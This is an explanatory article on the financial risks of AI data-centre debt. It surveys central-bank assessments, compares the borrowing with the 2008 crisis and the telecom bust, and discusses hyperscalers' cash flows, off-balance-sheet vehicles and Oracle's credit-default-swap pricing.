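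If many projects stopped, orders for chips would fall, and so would chipmakers' share prices. AI laboratories would then find it harder to raise money, and more tenants might fail. But the cancellations would also slow the spread of losses, because each unbuilt campus reduces the future supply of computing space, which supports rents at the finished ones. Cheaper chips would also help by making AI services cheaper to run.

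The wider economy would lose the spending on data centres. Aldasoro and colleagues compared AI investment with earlier booms in four countries and found that growth slowed by more than one percentage point on average when a boom ended. US GDP growth dropped sharply after the dot-com boom, the largest fall in their sample. This is only a rough guide because the comparison uses a handful of booms, several of which ended for unrelated reasons such as a fall in oil prices.

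In January 2026 the same researchers thought AI investment was "not particularly large by historical standards". Spending on data centres and chip factories was about 1% of US GDP in mid-2025, similar to the shale-oil boom of the 2010s and half the increase in IT investment in the 1990s. The booms in Japanese commercial property and Australian mining were more than five times as large, relative to GDP.

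That comparison is already out of date, because the five hyperscalers' capital spending is on course to rise from $416 billion in 2025 to $777 billion in 2026. The Fed now thinks the pace of investment may soon exceed that of the 1990s telecom boom. But many of the chips come from abroad, so if spending fell, part of the damage would be to chip-making countries instead of the US.

### How central banks judge the risk

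| Date | Institution | What it did | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | BIS researchers | compared AI loans and investment with other loans and past booms | risks "appear moderate" |
| March 2026 | BIS researchers | examined hyperscalers' borrowing through vehicles | closer links with private credit, insurers and banks |
| May 2026 | ECB | simulated a severe shock to private credit | limited direct losses, larger spillovers |
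| June 2026 | BIS | reviewed the world economy | an AI bust could hit credit markets as hard as 2008 |
| November 2026 | Fed | counted commitments and bank exposures | banks are sound, but complex financing could create weaknesses |
| November 2026 | ECB | counted commitments and compared the boom with past bubbles | more than $4tn of commitments, little direct exposure at euro-area banks |

The BIS seems to have become much more worried between January and June, partly because different people were writing. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees wrote the January bulletin, while Egemen Eren, Ingomar Krohn and Karamfil Todorov wrote the March note, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Hyperscalers’ Shadow Borrowing Bolsters Private Credit Risks* (2026). Both teams wrote in their own names, not for the BIS.

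The papers also disagree less than the headlines suggest. The January paper warns that vehicles "might mask leverage", and that losses could spread further than in past booms if the stock market fell as well. The March paper coins the term "shadow borrowing" for obligations that work like debt but stay off a company's balance sheet. The BIS note describes three ways trouble could spread: vehicles might be unable to refinance, private lenders might suddenly lose interest, and guarantees might fall due. It doesn't estimate how likely any of these is or how much it would cost. Eren returned to the subject in October with a bulletin on how these structures could spread losses.

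The BIS's annual report contained the strongest warning. It compared the possible damage to credit markets with that of 2008 and listed AI spending, circular financing and poorly disclosed pledges of assets as risks to the whole system, according to *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets as hard* (Constantin, 2026). *How AI boom exposes investors to risk, while a downturn could see* (Wu, 2026) reports the BIS's concern that AI companies were getting money through loosely regulated private credit. A fall in bond prices as bad as that of 2008 would cause bondholders heavy losses, but whether it also caused a wave of bank failures would depend on who owned the bonds and how those owners had paid for them.

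The ECB's simulation has three stages, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Investors first lose money on private credit, then on related markets for risky company debt, including loans to software firms, and finally on a much wider range of investments as prices fall across markets. Insurers lost the most in absolute terms, because they hold more shares and have weaker claims on private borrowers. Pension funds lost the most relative to their total assets.

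Euro area banks did better. They had €62.5 billion of exposure to private credit worldwide, equal to 0.2% of their assets and 2.5% of their equity, according to FStech's *Eurozone not systemically vulnerable to private credit risks, ECB says*. Losing a fifth of that money would reduce their equity by about 0.5%. The ECB concluded that a collapse in private credit alone would not cause a systemic crisis.

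This is reassuring about private credit in Europe, but the simulation doesn't quite test an AI slump. In such a slump, software loans might hold up well while hyperscalers' bonds and AI shares fell further than in the simulation. The ECB said that private credit could become "a more material source of credit risk" if exposures grew quickly and AI cash flows disappointed, according to the Financial Times' *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system*.

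By November the ECB sounded more alarmed. It drew parallels with the dot-com and subprime bubbles, and put big technology firms' off-balance-sheet commitments at over $4 trillion, more than the Fed's total partly because it included Anthropic. Yet Lagarde's letter from the same month describes euro-area exposure to AI debt as low for now. These views are compatible because a bubble in American technology debt could be dangerous even if European banks own little of it. The ECB's review adds that banks could still suffer through their strong links with non-banks.

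The Fed is less worried about banks than about the way the debt is growing. The New York Fed asked 23 people at banks, brokers, funds and advisory firms about the biggest threats to financial stability over the next 12 to 18 months. Twenty of them (87%) named AI, up from 10 of 20 (50%) in the spring. Their worries included high share prices and cyberattacks using AI as well as complicated debt, so the 87% is a poor measure of concern about data-centre loans.

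The Bank of England also sees the scale and breadth of AI financing as a threat, according to Morningstar. No central bank has published an estimate of how likely an AI debt crisis is. Central banks mostly agree that the exposures are growing fast and that nobody can see all of them.

### The comparison with 2008

Before the 2008 crisis, Citigroup kept assets off its balance sheet in separate entities called structured investment vehicles. In December 2007 it took $49 billion of those assets back to prevent downgrades and fire sales, Lichtenberg recalls. A technology company might do something similar. If one of Meta's vehicles were about to default because of a gap in the guarantee, Meta might pay more than it owed, because a default would make its next deal much more expensive. This would benefit lenders, but it means a company could end up paying more than its contracts require.

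Credit ratings are another similarity to the mortgage crisis. Before 2008, rating agencies gave top grades to many bonds backed by risky mortgages, partly because they expected only a limited number of homeowners to default together. Buyers of data-centre debt face a simpler version of this problem, because a pool of loans on ten campuses is less diversified than it looks if Oracle rents six of them. However, an agency can look up Oracle's accounts, whereas few investors in 2006 could check thousands of individual mortgages.

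Opacity is also a fair parallel. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, warned in November that poor information "can exacerbate selloffs when investor sentiment shifts", as Lichtenberg reports. If investors can't tell which funds own the bad loans, they may try to withdraw their money from all the funds.

The most important difference is how the debt's owners paid for it. Citigroup's vehicles bought assets that would take years to repay, using money they had to borrow again every few months. When their lenders stopped renewing in 2007, the vehicles needed cash immediately. Hyperion's noteholders can't demand their money back early just because they are nervous. Construction loans and funds' credit lines fall due sooner, so borrowers could struggle to refinance over several years, but a run within days seems much less likely.

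Lenders also borrowed far more heavily in 2008. At the end of 2007 Lehman Brothers had about $30 of assets for every $1 of its owners' money, so a fall of little more than 3% in the assets' value could wipe out that money. A private credit fund that has borrowed $1 for every $1 from its investors can lose half the value of its loans before the banks that lent to it lose anything.

AI debt is also smaller relative to the economy than subprime mortgages were, at least for now. Ara's *The ECB warns of the AI bubble* (2026) puts subprime mortgages at $1.5 trillion in 2006, or 10.9% of US GDP, and all private credit at about half that share. Much AI debt is in public bonds, so total AI debt is a better comparison than private credit. The previous section's rough total for AI debt of all kinds, $1.3 trillion to $1.6 trillion, is about 4% to 5% of a US economy of some $32 trillion.

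If AI debt grew by $800 billion a year, close to the current pace of new borrowing, it would reach 10.9% of GDP, the level subprime mortgage debt reached, in about three years. It will probably take longer, because some new bonds only replace old ones. Even then, the borrowers would be different, since Microsoft and Alphabet have enormous profits, while subprime homeowners often couldn't afford their payments once the initial low rate ended.

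The ECB's list of resemblances also includes loans that outlast the assets they paid for. This best fits a hyperscaler that buys chips with money from 30-year bonds. It can repay the bonds from other income after the chips are scrapped, provided the rest of its business stays healthy.

The telecom bust of 2000 to 2002 seems a better guide than the 2008 financial crisis, and the Fed uses it as a comparison. Shareholders and bondholders lost a great deal, and large companies such as WorldCom went bankrupt. Banks took losses, but the banking system survived and the recession was mild. One weakness is that private credit was tiny then, and insurers owned much less debt that is hard to sell.

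### The case for resilience

The best argument that the financial system could withstand the losses is the hyperscalers' cash flow. They have signed about $1.3 trillion of leases that haven't started. Spread evenly over 15 years, these would cost about $87 billion a year, or 12% of the roughly $730 billion of operating cash flow that PIMCO's figures imply for 2026. The hyperscalers can easily afford this rent if they spend less on new data centres. Halving their capital spending for one year would save about $390 billion, which would cover more than four years of rent.

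Most of them have also borrowed little relative to their earnings, and many developers have leases with ten years or more to run. Demand is strong now. Customers have signed about $2 trillion of contracts with the big cloud providers, and the rent for older chips rose in early 2026. The stronger tenants would have trouble paying only if a slump reversed all this.

The lenders also have long-term funding. Slok (2026), the chief economist at Apollo, argues in a paper for the ECB's 2026 forum that a pension fund with obligations 20 years away is a better lender to a 20-year data centre than a bank whose depositors can leave overnight. He cites research that found insurers are "safe hands" that help steady prices in a downturn. Apollo arranges many of these deals and owns a large annuity seller, so he has an interest in the argument. It is still sound as far as sudden withdrawals are concerned,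 and a lender that doesn't have to sell can wait until a data centre has a new tenant.

A patient lender still loses money if no tenant comes, and patience helps little when the lender's investments all depend on the same few companies. Suppose an insurer owns the debt of ten campuses, each with a 5% chance of default. If the ten are unrelated, the chance that three or more default is about 1%. If all ten depend completely on the same tenant, there is a 5% chance that every one of them defaults. The average loss is the same in both cases, but a very large loss is far more likely when the campuses share a tenant.

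If the hyperscalers cut spending, the $390 billion they saved would come out of the revenue of chip makers, builders and power-equipment companies. Nvidia makes more than half of its data-centre sales to hyperscalers, and it has guaranteed up to $105 billion for OpenAI's campus in Ohio. Cuts that made Meta's or Microsoft's rent payments more secure would therefore weaken Nvidia, which guarantees some of the riskiest tenants.

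Oracle is much less able to absorb a slump than the others. Its $260 billion of future leases would cost roughly $15 billion a year over 17 years, and it can't count on OpenAI's payments in a slump. There is therefore a strong case that lenders relying on rent from Microsoft or Alphabet would withstand one, but the case is considerably weaker for lenders relying on Oracle or on a neocloud without a guarantee.

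### What markets and supervisors are watching

A credit default swap (CDS) is a form of insurance against a company's default. The buyer pays a yearly premium, and the seller makes up the loss if the company doesn't repay its debt. The premium gives a rough idea of how likely investors think a default is:

Yearly chance of default ≈ premium / share of the debt lost in a default

In mid-2025, five-year insurance against an Oracle default cost less than 0.4% of the insured amount a year. By early December it cost more than 1.2%, the most since 2009. S&P cut Oracle to the lowest investment-grade rating seven months later. If lenders would lose 60% of their money in a default, a premium of 1.2% implies a 2% chance of default each year, or nearly 10% over five years.

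The true chance was probably lower, because sellers want to earn something for taking the risk, and a bank stuck with Oracle-linked construction loans may buy protection at almost any reasonable price. The March BIS note found that premiums had risen across the hyperscalers, especially those with lower ratings, and attributed the rise both to the amount of debt they were selling and to doubts about whether the projects would pay off. The ECB found that hyperscalers' bonds had underperformed other corporate bonds, which suggests that investors want more interest than the ratings alone would imply.

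The effect on other borrowers has been small. Lagarde reports that large bond sales by hyperscalers raised the hyperscalers' own borrowing costs in dollars and euros, but had only slight, temporary effects on similar companies and no significant effect on European government bonds. Investors are charging some companies more to borrow, above all Oracle and CoreWeave. They don't yet seem to expect a general credit crisis, although markets also seemed calm in early 2007, before the financial crisis.

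Supervisors have better information about banks than about anyone else. EconoTimes reports that the Fed's annual stress test covers the large banks' AI exposures along with the rest of their lending. It measures whether each bank could survive a severe recession with its own loans and trading positions. It isn't designed to trace a loss from a neocloud to a fund in one country and an insurer in another.

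Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chairman, said in November that its staff had started to model several futures for AI, from a growth boom to a disappointment. The Bank of England has gone further in testing non-banks. In December 2025 it began an exercise with banks and large private-market firms to find out how each would react to a severe global downturn, and whether their reactions would make the downturn worse. It planned to publish the final results in early 2027.
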